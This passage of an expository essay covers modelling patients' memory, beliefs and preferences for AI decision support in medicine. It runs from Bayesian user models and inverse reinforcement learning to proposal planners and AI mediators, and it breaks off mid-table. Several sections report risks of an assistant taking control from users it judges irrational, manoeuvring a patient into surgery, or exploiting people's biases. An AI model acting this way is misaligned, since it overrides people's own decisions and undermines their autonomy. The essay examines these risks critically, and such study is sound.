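Computational rationality, the assumption that people do as well as their limited mental resources allow, is one way to make sense of choices like Ruth's. A choice that looks foolish from outside may be sensible given what the person could remember or work out. Bounded rationality is only the idea that people have limits. The further assumption that they do their best within those limits lets a computer predict how someone with a particular limit would behave. The computer can then infer a person's limits by trying out different ones and keeping those that best predict what the person did.

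Researchers have built models of this kind for eye movements, pointing, typing and driving, but few that deal with memory in general. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) propose one in *More Than Irrational* and give the example of someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several unlikely places. The search seems irrational to anyone who knows where the phone is, but it makes sense if she misremembers where she last used it.

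In their model, a person stores each thing she observes. At every later step, each stored observation may fade or change, at a rate that differs between people. She then works out what is probably true by Bayes' rule, using her memories as they now are. Finally, she chooses an action that suits this belief:

P(action) ∝ exp(τ × expected value of the action, given her belief)

A higher τ means she picks the better action more reliably. Her reasoning is sound, and only the memories it starts from are faulty. Ruth could have reached 45% this way if, by Thursday, she had forgotten the 60% her surgeon gave her on Monday and fallen back on an impression that most people with throat cancer die of it.

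To help her, a system would need to know how fast she forgets and what she believes now, but it cannot observe either. Zhu and colleagues estimate the two together using nested particle filtering. The method keeps a set of guesses about how fast she forgets and, for each of those, a set of guesses about what she remembers. Whenever she acts, it moves every guessed memory forward one step, works out what someone with that memory would believe, and calculates how likely that person would be to act as she did. It then gives more weight to the guesses under which her action was more likely and less to the others.

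Suppose the system starts with equal probabilities for slow and fast forgetting, and the patient asks again how many people survive surgery. In this invented example, the chance that she would ask again is 10% if she forgets slowly and 60% if she forgets fast. Her question therefore raises the probability that she forgets fast from 50% to 86% (0.60 divided by 0.70). In most of the system's guesses about her memory that involve fast forgetting, she has already forgotten the surgeon's figure, so her question also makes it more likely that she no longer knows it.

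### The maze and the assistant

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated users in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user must reach the arm at the top with the same object. The reward shrinks with every step, and the user sees only the nearest squares.

A user with perfect memory takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. If the user has a 40% chance of forgetting each sighting at every step, the user stays to collect several. This is sensible because a single sighting has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). When the chance of forgetting is 70%, the user goes back to check again before choosing an arm. At 100%, looking is pointless, so the user guesses. An observer who assumed perfect memory would count staying and going back as mistakes.

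After 100 steps, the estimated rate of forgetting was on average within 0.01 of the true rate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps. But different rates can produce similar behaviour, and in one run both the true rate of 0.4 and a rate of 0.6 seemed plausible for a time. Estimation was slower and less accurate when users acted very erratically.

Zhu and colleagues then added an AI assistant that could say nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or tell the user which way to go for a larger one. The assistant learned to say nothing to users with good memories. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and directions, and the reminders often came just before the final turn. It gave mostly directions to users who forgot almost at once, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

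These experiments used only simulated users. The same model generated the users and interpreted their behaviour, so the results show that the method works if people forget in the way the model assumes. The users also believed every reminder and followed directions whenever they were unsure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

For medicine, the biggest gap is that the system knew from the start what the users wanted, so when a user turned back, it didn't have to consider that the user might prefer the other arm. A patient who asks about survival for the third time may have forgotten the answer, but she may also be checking whether two doctors agree, or putting off telling her surgeon that she doesn't want the operation. The distinction between reminders and directions is still useful, because a reminder that survival is 60% would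 help Ruth and do Nora no harm, whereas a direction to have surgery would be wrong for Nora.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Inferring what people want from what they do is difficult even if they never make mistakes, because several sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use for this, and both fields face the problem. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If Nora doubled the value she puts on every outcome, she would make the same choices.

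Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the ambiguity becomes much worse once people can make mistakes. They divide a person into her preferences and a "planner", which turns preferences into actions and contains all her biases. Even an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation can attribute any preferences to her, given a suitable planner. This is because there is always a possible planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever her preferences were.

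Nora's refusal therefore has some strange explanations as well as the obvious one.

| What Nora wants | How she reasons | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The results of radiation | Well | Radiation |
| The results of surgery | Backwards, always picking what she wants least | Radiation |
| Nothing in particular | Not at all, since she acts by reflex | Radiation |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A programmer can turn the first row of the table into the second by reversing Nora's preferences and her reasoning, which takes very little code. The reflex explanation may even be simpler than a realistic account of Nora, which would have to specify each of her biases and its strength, including details such as irrelevant numbers influencing what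 people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This comparison with a realistic account is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, and a scientist who only wants predictions can use either. The difference matters to a doctor, though, because the first row of the table supports radiation for Nora and the second supports surgery. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a system that assumes nothing about how people reason can't rule out doing at least half as much harm as the worst possible policy.

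Ruth's change of mind does not by itself prove that she had made a mistake, because her reaction to the correct figure is also behaviour, and the same argument applies to it. Someone could insist that the figure confused her and that her first answer was what she really wanted. To reject this, we have to assume that people usually choose better when they know the facts. Nearly everyone would accept that, but it is a judgement about good reasoning, and no observation of Ruth could establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions.

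Their result rules out learning a patient's values without any assumptions. This is less discouraging for medicine than it sounds, because doctors and patients already share many assumptions, including that patients rarely want the opposite of what they choose. The important questions are which further assumptions a system makes and whether they are true of the patient.

### Assumptions and questions that help

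The most common assumption, used in discrete choice experiments and the maze, is that people usually choose the best option and otherwise make random mistakes. It works badly when mistakes are systematic. If Ruth made six similar choices because of the same false belief, a model based on random mistakes would only assign a higher probability to her hating the idea of losing her voice.

A patient who is still learning about her illness is harder to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that even if a person's choices become nearly optimal over time, an observer can generally infer only which action she prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the others. An observer who assumes that her mistakes are random slips can infer more. But she would fit that assumption perfectly only if she knew exactly how good each option was for her, which a newly diagnosed patient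 does not.

The system can more easily find out what Ruth believes by asking her how many of 100 patients she thinks survive surgery. It can then learn about her values by asking how many would have to survive before she chose surgery. If she knows that radiation offers 40%, her answer should be 50, because 0.50 × 0.8 is 0.40. Nora's should be 67. The true figure of 60 is above Ruth's threshold and below Nora's, so correcting a mistaken belief could change Ruth's decision but not Nora's. Few patients could give such exact answers, and the wording of the questions might influence what they say, but a rough answer would often be enough.

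Some patients have both a false belief and an unusual preference. If a third patient believed that survival was 45% and also valued life without a voice at 0.6, surgery would be worth 0.27 to her, and 0.36 after she learned the correct figure. She would refuse surgery both times. Her second refusal shows only that her mistake made no difference to the decision, not that she was well informed at first.

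Another approach is to look at how someone reached a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who has an excellent hand and must decide whether to call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but her opponent is playing very confidently. If she calls, she may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The steps of her reasoning would show whether she was thinking about the cards or about his behaviour. Similarly, a patient who refuses an operation because she thinks most people die after it is relying on a belief her doctor can check, while one who refuses because she sings in a choir is giving a reason based on her values.

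People may also choose their answers for the effect they will have, as the players of the word-guessing game seemed to do. *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems* (Peltola, Celikok and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that estimates from people's answers how far they are planning ahead and how far they are simply reporting what they think. A patient who expects her surgeon to press her might say that losing her voice would be unbearable when she only means that it would be very bad. A system that took her literally would underestimate how much she values life without a voice. It could also mistake a sincere answer for a tactic, so it should ask her again before discounting what she said.

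### What treatment records reveal about clinicians

Researchers have used the same ideas to study clinicians, whose decisions hospitals record in large numbers. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the goals that would make the recorded decisions as close to optimal as possible. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) instead fixes the goals in advance, because an investigator can often say what a diagnosis ought to achieve, and infers how the clinician seems to depart from them. The model measures how consistently the clinician picks the best action, how optimistic their picture of the world is, and how readily they change their beliefs in response to new evidence.

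They first tried this on simulated diagnosticians. Half of the simulated patients were ill, and each test was right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 36, and each test used lost 1. An unbiased diagnostician waited for three positive tests in a row before diagnosing disease, when the probability of disease is about 93%. Two biased ones diagnosed disease after two positive tests, when the probability is about 84%. One exaggerated what the tests had shown, and the other judged them correctly but settled for less evidence.

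Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not distinguish the diagnostician who exaggerated from the one who stopped early. It estimated that a wrong diagnosis mattered 2.7 times as much as a correct one to the first and 2.6 times as much to the second, when the true ratio was 3.6. Both therefore seemed not to care enough about mistakes. Jarrett and colleagues' method told them apart, which matters because they need different help. Teaching what a positive test proves would not help a diagnostician who already knows.

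Jarrett and colleagues then analysed the records of 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, looking at when clinicians ordered brain scans. The clinicians seemed optimistic overall but close to neutral with women, patients over 75 and patients with a gene that raises the risk of the disease. The result is plausible because it fits medical knowledge about who is at risk, but nobody asked the clinicians what they had been thinking. A study schedule may also have determined some of the scans. The estimates depend on the values the researchers chose, such as 2.5 points for reaching more than 90% certainty and a penalty of 1 point per scan. Jarrett and colleagues say that the model describes clinicians as if they reasoned this way, without claiming that they do.

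A clinician may also know something that the record leaves out. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give one treatment to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If the data don't include blood pressure, the doctors seem to prefer the more common treatment and to choose wrongly 25% of the time, although every decision was right. This could easily happen in intensive care, where researchers have inferred clinicians' aims from records of sepsis, low blood pressure and ventilation.

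Benac and colleagues therefore assume that the clinicians are competent and ask how much missing information would make their decisions look optimal. Their method first finds the goals that best explain all the recorded decisions, then the smallest adjustment for each patient that would explain what those goals don't. In tests, the adjustments grew with the amount of important information the researchers had removed. The method can't show what information is missing, and if a clinician is biased, it will treat the bias as good judgement based on unrecorded facts. Jarrett and colleagues' approach may instead mistake such judgement for bias.

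It can also be hard to tell an error from a preference when clinicians reject a computer's recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) contrasts a new nurse practitioner who rejects a drug because it is unfamiliar with an experienced doctor who rejects it because the patient's potassium is 5.6. It proposes estimating clinicians' competence separately from their preferences, so that a system does not learn to avoid the drug from someone who has never used it. But experience doesn't always show who is right, since a senior doctor can reject a drug out of habit and a new nurse can notice a dangerous blood result.

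### When a system calls a refusal a bias

The method of fixing the goals and inferring the errors could harm patients. Suppose a hospital's system sets the value of life without a voice at 0.8 for everyone, because that is the average among its patients. Nora refuses surgery. With that value, her refusal makes sense only if she thinks fewer than 50% survive the operation, so the system wrongly records her as a pessimist. Her beliefs about survival match the trials, and she refuses because she values life without a voice at less than 0.8.

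Even if she tells the system that she knows the figure, it may still treat her refusal as an error. A system that can add further biases to its model of her could attribute the refusal to fear, denial or a failure to imagine how well people adapt. The studies of spinal injury and dialysis suggest that patients do make that last mistake, so the explanation would sound reasonable. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that some combination of errors will always reconcile the value the system assumes she holds with whatever she does. Unless the hospital decides in advance what would count as evidence that she means her refusal, nothing she says can show that the system is wrong.

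The label also matters because it changes what counts as helping Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that a machine trying to satisfy the preferences it attributes to an irrational person will score higher by overriding that person's actions. They write that such a machine "would take control away from an irrational human." They admit that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination. Until it does, nothing in a system that scores only outcomes favours informing Nora over manoeuvring her into surgery.

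Checking only refusals would add a further bias. A patient might believe that surgery gives her a 90% chance of survival and value life without a voice at 0.5. Surgery is then worth 0.45 to her, so she agrees to it. If she knew the true chance was 60%, surgery would be worth 0.30 to her and she would choose radiation. Her mistake is larger than Ruth's and she will lose her voice because of it, but nobody will look for the mistake because she agreed with her doctor. A fair system would ask patients who accept a recommendation the same questions it asks those who refuse.

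Defenders of these systems can reply that clinicians already judge patients' reasoning without stating their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people routinely call one another irrational and often agree about it. Behaviour alone can't justify those judgements, so people must share assumptions about what others want and what sensible thinking looks like. Such judgements can protect a patient, as when a psychiatric evaluation found depression behind a refusal by Miller's patient with multiple sclerosis. They can also be badly wrong. The doctors who greatly overestimated how many breast cancer patients made keeping the breast their top priority might well have seen a request for mastectomy as confused. A computer's assumption that a voice is worth 0.2 is at least recorded as a number, which people can find and challenge.

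This is a good reason to write the assumptions down. *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures* (Collins, Berke and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might work, using a prototype for diagnosis. An LLM writes a short program that lists the possible illnesses and how likely each is, and the prototype then runs a standard probability calculation on it. A physician on the team thought the prototype gave heart attack far too high a probability in two of the four test cases. Because the probabilities are in the program, a clinician could find the line responsible, change it and run the calculation again. If a user model took the same form, Nora could read the line that sets her value at 0.8 and correct it.

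The reply does not justify letting a system act on its own judgement. Clinicians may agree because they have similar backgrounds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which answer to the same puzzle is rational. A patient can argue with one doctor or find another, but a hospital's software may apply the same assumption to every patient.

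A system could avoid most of this danger by reporting a disagreement about facts instead of diagnosing a bias. It could tell the doctor that Ruth puts survival at 45%, while the rate in the trials was 60%, which would give the doctor something to discuss with her. It would send no message about Nora. If Ruth could repeat the correct figure and still refused, the doctor would have good reason to treat her refusal as a preference.

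This doesn't resolve every case. A patient may repeat the 60% correctly and say that it doesn't apply to her, because her brother died after the same operation. She may be giving one vivid memory more weight than a trial, or her family may have a heart condition that is missing from her chart. The doctor can't tell which is true without asking how he died.

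## Choosing advice that a person can evaluate

The doctor could next ask how the brother died, repeat the survival figure or suggest a second opinion. An AI system with a user model faces the same kind of choice at every turn. Even with a good estimate of what the patient wants, believes and remembers, it still has to choose which question, explanation or proposal to give her. The best treatment is not always the best thing to propose first, because a patient who can't judge a proposal may turn down good advice or agree to bad advice.

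### Advising a biased user

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?" and leaves the decisions to the user. It starts with no information about the user's goals or biases and infers both from what the user does after each suggestion. Its user model assumes that a person picks the best action she can think of and compares it with the suggestion. The more she prefers the suggestion, the more likely she is to switch.

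In one simulated task, users planned a day of sightseeing, and about half of them would not consider adding a place more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that worked out which users had this bias did better than versions that assumed everyone or nobody had it. In another task, users managed a stock of three products while overestimating or underestimating demand. They earned 185.5 points on average with advice and 123.7 without it. A system that watched the user for ten steps and then took over earned 165.6. Even a system that took over with perfect knowledge of the user's goals earned 187.6, barely more than users earned with advice.

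De Peuter and Kaski think advice works well largely because users ignore bad suggestions, whereas nobody stops a bad automatic decision. This protects users only if they can recognise bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate user model could exploit a person's biases to weaken that person's control.

### When people accept a proposal

A large change is usually harder to judge than a small one. A programmer may reject a complete rewrite of some code, even if it is better than a small fix, because checking it would take too long. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, build this into the user model. They use the term evaluability for how easily a person can judge a proposal, and give the chance that she accepts it as

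P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

- **ΔV** is the gain: how much more the user values the proposed plan than her present one.
- **d** is the distance between the two plans, or how much would change.
- **g(d)** converts distance into difficulty. If g(d) = d², a change twice as large is four times as hard to evaluate.
- **ρ** is how strongly difficulty puts this particular user off.
- **κ** is how decisively she responds. When it is near zero, she accepts or refuses almost at random. When it is high, she nearly always accepts if the gain exceeds the penalty for difficulty and refuses if it doesn't.
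- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It turns zero into 50%.

The formula follows from the idea that thinking takes effort, so a person departs from their default response only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. Zhu and colleagues assume that people are more inclined to refuse by default when the proposed change is larger, citing research on people's preference for leaving things as they are.

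Suppose κ = 1, g(d) = d² and each extra unit of distance adds one point of value, so ΔV = d. The table shows the chance of acceptance for a typical user (ρ = 0.5) and for users who are slightly less or slightly more deterred by difficulty.

| Distance | Gain | Typical user (ρ = 0.5) | Less put off (ρ = 0.4) | More put off (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
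| 3 | 3 | 18% | 35% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 8% | 0.4% |

The proposal at distance 3 is worth three times as much to the typical user as the one at distance 1, but she refuses it more than four times out of five.

Her answer can also help the assistant estimate ρ. At distance 1, all three users respond in nearly the same way, so the assistant learns little from a yes or no about which one is answering. At distance 4, nearly everyone refuses. The answer is most useful at about distance 3, where the less hesitant user is four times as likely to accept as the more hesitant one. Zhu and colleagues use Fisher information to measure how much can be learned about an unknown quantity from an answer. It equals κ²g(d)²p(1 − p), where *p* is the chance of acceptance. For the typical user, it is 0.2 at distance 1, 4 at distance 2, 12 at distance 3 and 4.5 at distance 4.

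An assistant provably always learns most about what a user can evaluate from proposals she is more likely to refuse than accept, provided that the difficulty of judging a proposal eventually outgrows its value. An assistant that always makes the proposal most likely to be accepted will therefore miss the most informative ones. A single refusal is ambiguous, since she may dislike the proposal or be unable to judge it. If she then accepts a smaller change in the same direction, difficulty becomes the more likely explanation.

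### Planning two proposals ahead

Zhu and colleagues use the formula in a planner called ProSE-Plan. For each possible proposal, the planner calculates how a yes or a no would change its estimate of the user, and which proposal would then be best. It weights the results by the probability of each answer and chooses the proposal with the best expected outcome.

The test used simulated users in a network shaped like a corridor that splits into four branches. Each user wanted to reach the end of one branch, and the assistant, which was not told which branch, could make five proposals. Whenever the user accepted one, she moved to the proposed point. In the hardest version, reaching her goal was worth 9.5 points to her, but the penalty for evaluating a jump there from the start was 10.8, so she would probably refuse it. Stopping first at the end of the corridor made both moves acceptable, because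 the first gained her 1.5 points against a penalty of 1.2 and the second gained her 8 against a penalty of 4.8.

A second test allowed only two proposals and had two goals, worth 5 points and 4 points to the user. The assistant could propose a goal immediately or first propose a stepping stone towards one. The user would probably accept the stepping stone only if it led to the goal she preferred. The table shows how often users in each test reached their preferred goal across 200 runs.

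| Method | How it chooses | Corridor | Stepping stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any proposal | 9.5% | 42.5% |
| Value-greedy | Picks the most valuable proposal, ignoring difficulty | 0% | – |
| Threshold | Picks the most valuable proposal within a set distance | 0% | – |
| Population-myopic | Plans one step, assuming average sensitivity to difficulty | 20.0% | – |
| Personalised-myopic | Plans one step, estimating this user's sensitivity | 21.5% | 55.0% |
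| Belief-frozen | Plans two steps, but not for what the first answer will teach it | – | 55.5% |
| ProSE-Plan | Plans two steps, including what it will learn | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Oracle | Plans two steps, knowing the user's goal and limits | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Estimating the individual user's limits made almost no difference in the corridor unless the assistant also planned ahead. In the second test, ProSE-Plan offered a stepping stone first in every run, while the one-step and belief-frozen planners never did. But users benefited less than one would expect from the success rates, because the wrong goal was worth nearly as much as the right one. They averaged 4.73 points with ProSE-Plan, compared with 4.53 with the personalised one-step planner.

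ProSE-Plan's advantage in the corridor disappeared when distant proposals were easy to evaluate, and shrank when the corridor was already worth a lot. All the users were simulated, and they followed exactly the formula that the planner assumed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic system would need more responses than yes and no, a faster search method, and a measure of distance suited to the task.

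### Small steps in a consultation

Suppose a patient with throat cancer plans to have radiation, although surgery would suit her values better. Changing the radiation schedule is at distance 1 from her plan, adding chemotherapy at distance 2, and removing her larynx at distance 3. The gains and other numbers are the same as for the typical user above.

An assistant that aims to have its advice accepted will suggest the new schedule, which she has a 62% chance of accepting. It might then suggest other small adjustments, all sensible and easy to judge. In the simulated corridor, small steps led towards the goal, but no series of changes to a radiation plan leads to surgery, so she could accept every suggestion without ever comparing the two treatments.

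Shared decision-making requires that she hear about surgery even if it is hard to judge, so the assistant should use evaluability to decide how to order and explain the options, without leaving any out. The assistant can also make a difficult option easier to evaluate. The formula treats ρ as fixed, but a doctor might lower it by showing survival as counts of patients, or by arranging for her to meet someone who lives without a larynx. If this reduced ρ from 0.5 to 0.2, her chance of accepting surgery would rise from 18% to 77%. The meeting is a small step that she can easily accept or decline, and it helps her make the comparison.

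Proposing a treatment to learn from the patient's refusal is harder to defend. In the simulation, a refusal only uses up one turn. In a clinic, an unexpected suggestion of surgery could frighten a patient or make her think that her cancer has got worse, and she has not agreed to take part in an experiment. She might also accept. If the system suggested an operation as a test, when it did not rate that operation best for her, there would be an 18% chance that she agreed to it. ProSE-Plan gives weight to information only if it should improve the user's final outcome, which is a partial safeguard, but a patient can be harmed before that benefit arrives. A safer rule is to propose a treatment only if the clinician would be content for her to accept it. The system can find out whether she can compare two options by asking her.

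### Agreeing without understanding

In the formula, people who can't judge a proposal tend to refuse it. Many patients instead go along with whatever the doctor suggests, especially if they believe that the doctor makes the decisions. Difficulty makes them more likely to agree, which would require a negative ρ, and the model doesn't allow one. ProSE-Plan would wrongly treat such a patient's agreement as evidence that she valued the proposal and could evaluate it. It might then offer her larger changes, and she would agree to those too.

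A higher acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Suppose that two patients each have a 77% chance of accepting surgery when it would benefit them. One has understood the explanation, so her ρ is 0.2. If surgery would leave her three points worse off, she would accept it less than 1% of the time. The other accepts whatever her doctor proposes 77% of the time, whether or not it would benefit her. The difference would show in their choices only if someone gave them bad advice, which would be unethical. Asking each patient to explain in her own words the options and what she would be giving up could reveal it safely. Rewarding a system for users' approval would give it no incentive to check their understanding.

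AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes a Harvard system that adjusts how much help it gives each user. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from feedback which actions work. One motive is that people who rely too much on AI can learn less about the subject. A patient with a long illness has a similar reason to want more than a correct answer, since her later choices will depend on what she understood about the earlier ones.

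### When personalised predictions backfire

Doctors' predictions can also be wrong, and a patient may misjudge accurate figures. *Shared Decision Making Under Bounded Rationality* presents a mathematical model in which both make mistakes. The model has two treatments, each better on a different outcome. In the throat-cancer case, surgery would be better for survival and radiation for speech. Patients differ in which outcome matters more to them, and one treatment is better for the average patient. The doctor can use average results or predictions for the individual, and either the doctor or the patient can choose the treatment.

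| | Average results | Individual predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor chooses** | Everyone gets the same treatment | Treatment depends on the patient's predicted outcomes |
| **Patient chooses** | Treatment depends on the patient's values | Treatment depends on both |

If nobody made mistakes, letting patients use individual predictions to choose would be at least as good as any other arrangement. Tuncalp, Ibrahim and colleagues work out in the online appendix when mistakes change this.

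When the doctor chooses, they may take a noisy clue, such as an uncertain risk score, too seriously. The next table applies their formula to invented numbers, with the standard treatment 1 point better for the average patient. The left-hand column gives the standard deviation of the true differences between patients that the clue can reveal. The other columns show what the average patient gains or loses when the doctor uses the clue.

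| Differences the clue reveals | Doctor gives the clue the right weight | Doctor gives it twice the right weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | +0.004 | −0.038 |
| 1.0 | +0.083 | +0.044 |

A doctor who weighs the clue correctly does no worse on average by using it. A doctor who gives it too much weight loses most when it is moderately informative, because a weak clue rarely changes the treatment and a strong one is worth following even when the doctor overreacts to it.

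When the patient chooses, individual predictions can make outcomes worse even if the doctor weighs everything correctly. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, by 0.6 for half of the patients and by 1.4 for the other half, and the doctor knows which half each patient is in. The patients misjudge the difference between the treatments by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they all see the average figure, 98% choose surgery. If they see their own figures, the share rises to 99.7% in the half with more to gain but falls to 88% in the other half. The average benefit from having surgery available drops from 0.977 to 0.964 points.

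This happens because the individual figures turn some clear choices into close ones, where people make more mistakes, and can barely help patients who were already choosing correctly. Surgery was best for everyone in the group, so the figures could not lead any patient to a better option than surgery.

The result reverses for patients with only a weak preference. Suppose surgery is better by 0.2 points on average, but worse by 0.2 for half the group and better by 0.6 for the rest. If patients see only the average figure, 66% of each half choose surgery. If they see their own figures, 34% of those who would do worse with surgery choose it, compared with 88% of those who would do better. The average benefit then rises from 0.13 to 0.23 points.

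The doctor's and the patient's errors also interact. According to Tuncalp and colleagues, individual predictions can leave patients worse off when the average difference between the treatments for patients of that type exceeds √(2*s*²/*a*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the patient's error and *a* is the weight the doctor gives the clue (1 is correct). In these examples *s* is 0.5, so the limit is 0.71 points if the doctor weighs the clue correctly and 0.50 if the doctor doubles its weight. An overconfident doctor therefore puts more patients at risk. Above the limit, predictions still help if patients' outcomes differ enough.

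The losses in these examples are small, and the model includes no patient data to show how large they are in practice. Even so, a user model could be useful for checking whether the patient's own predictions change which option best fits her values. If they don't, the doctor could give her the figures and add that the same treatment fits her values best whether she relies on those figures or on her own predictions. She would have all the information and be less likely to make a mistake on a choice that only looks close.

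In the model, letting patients choose can also leave them worse off if they badly misread the trade-offs and the best treatment differs little from patient to patient. At the extreme, patients choose at random, so half of them get the treatment that is worse for the average patient. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) considers the same tension more generally, using medical treatment as an example. People who choose for themselves can use private information that a planner lacks, but they may also act on mistaken beliefs.

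The model is a weak argument for leaving the choice to doctors. It assumes that the doctor knows exactly what the average patient values, but real doctors often misjudge their patients' priorities. It also gives no value to making one's own decision, and it treats patients' errors as fixed, although a good conversation might reduce them.

### Discussing disagreements with an AI

A patient who can only accept or refuse a recommendation cannot say that she agrees with only part of it. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that lets people discuss the parts of a recommendation. They tested it by having participants predict whether a US university would admit graduate applicants. Participants first rated how much each fact about an applicant, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the chance of admission. They then saw the AI's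 ratings and discussed the disagreements with an LLM that drew its evidence from a separate prediction model. Both the participant and the AI could revise their ratings.

The study's 153 participants each judged four applicants. Those who discussed the case with the AI were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% of those who saw only its recommendation and an explanation. They followed wrong recommendations 47% of the time instead of 65%, and were not significantly more likely to reject correct ones. About a third of them (15 of 48) noticed that the AI was marking applicants down for coming from Asia. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who had no AI. They also trusted the AI less, and spent a median of 236 seconds on each decision instead of 33.

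Ma and colleagues chose hard cases, on which the AI was right only about half the time. Relying less on such an AI does little harm, so the results might differ with a more accurate one. The extra three minutes would also take up a large part of a short appointment, though a patient could have the discussion at home.

The rule by which the AI changes its mind would need to be different in medicine. The new rating is an average of the AI's and the person's:

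new rating = [(1 − *U*) × AI's rating + *S* × person's rating] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, as scored by the LLM, both from 0 to 1. Using them to combine the AI's estimate with the person's is reasonable for a question of fact. But suppose the AI estimates that Nora values life without a voice at 0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.4, and she says 0.6. If the LLM scores her argument at 0.6, the system settles on 0.70. If she is less articulate and scores 0.2, it settles on 0.75. Both are above the threshold of 0.67, so the system would recommend surgery, although her own figure is below the threshold and favors radiation. A medical version should base the survival figures on evidence and replace the AI's estimate of the patient's values with her own answer, however well she argues for it.

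Even a system that only helps people think may influence their values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 200 adults in which talking to an LLM presented as a thinking partner temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns.

### Patient, family and clinician

Some decisions go wrong because the people involved understand the problem differently. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a fictional 16-year-old, Alex, who has chronic kidney disease but feels well. His clinician prescribes a strict low-salt diet to protect his kidneys, and Alex and his parent agree without raising concerns. At home, the parent cooks carefully and asks a chatbot for meal plans, but the plans don't suit the family's budget or tastes. At school, Alex eats crisps and fast food with his friends. The clinician is thinking about long-term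 risk, the parent about following the rules, and Alex about having a normal life, but none of them has told the others.

Chung and colleagues propose an AI mediator that would help all three see the same facts, agree on what they mean and anticipate the consequences. Before an appointment, it would record meals and ask Alex when the diet was hardest to follow. During the appointment, it would show how his blood pressure might change if he followed the diet fully or only partly. The clinician might then learn that school lunches are the main problem and suggest a diet Alex could keep to. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked that the case was realistic, but nobody has tested the mediator.

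It would depend on Alex reporting the crisps, which he may not do if his parent can see the record. Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty in *CareMirror*, when they showed 14 family caregivers of people with dementia a prototype for tracking the caregivers' own wellbeing. The caregivers saw value in telling clinicians how they were coping if it led to useful help. But they wanted to control what the clinic received, and automatic sharing could make them less candid. They also wanted AI to help them express themselves without speaking for them.

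Giving people this control can lead to worse treatment. If Alex doesn't mention the crisps, his clinician may conclude that the diet has failed and prescribe more medication. A mediator could instead ask Alex whether it may tell the clinician only that school lunches are difficult, not what he ate. That would be enough to start the conversation, and Alex would have no reason to falsify the record.

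*In the Middle, Not on Top* (2026) reports a study of a working mediator called CLEAR with 20 patients and eight healthcare providers. Gong, Meng and colleagues designed CLEAR for places where a provider may see 40 to 80 patients a day, for five to seven minutes each. After a visit, patients can use it to put instructions into simpler language and draft questions, and the provider receives a summary of what the patient is unsure about. Patients said they felt less embarrassed about asking basic questions and came back with clearer ones. Providers said they needed less time to prepare.

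Gong and colleagues warn that CLEAR's summaries can leave out a patient's doubts and still become the official account of what she thinks, especially when she sees a different doctor each time. "Declines surgery" would be an accurate summary for both Ruth and Nora, but it would give the next doctor no reason to ask Ruth what she thinks the survival rate is. The mistake would be easier to find if each patient's own words and the figure she had in mind were kept next to the summary, and if she could correct the summary.

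## How clinicians use and overuse AI advice

Clinicians who receive a summary, diagnosis or suggested treatment from an AI system have to decide how far to trust it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI only when it is more likely to be right than they are. This is hard because good and bad advice usually look the same.

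### When the clinician and the AI disagree

Suppose a scan shows either a fracture or no fracture. A clinician classifies 80% of such scans correctly and an AI classifies 85% correctly. Their errors are independent, so the AI is as accurate on the scans the clinician gets wrong as it is on the others.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
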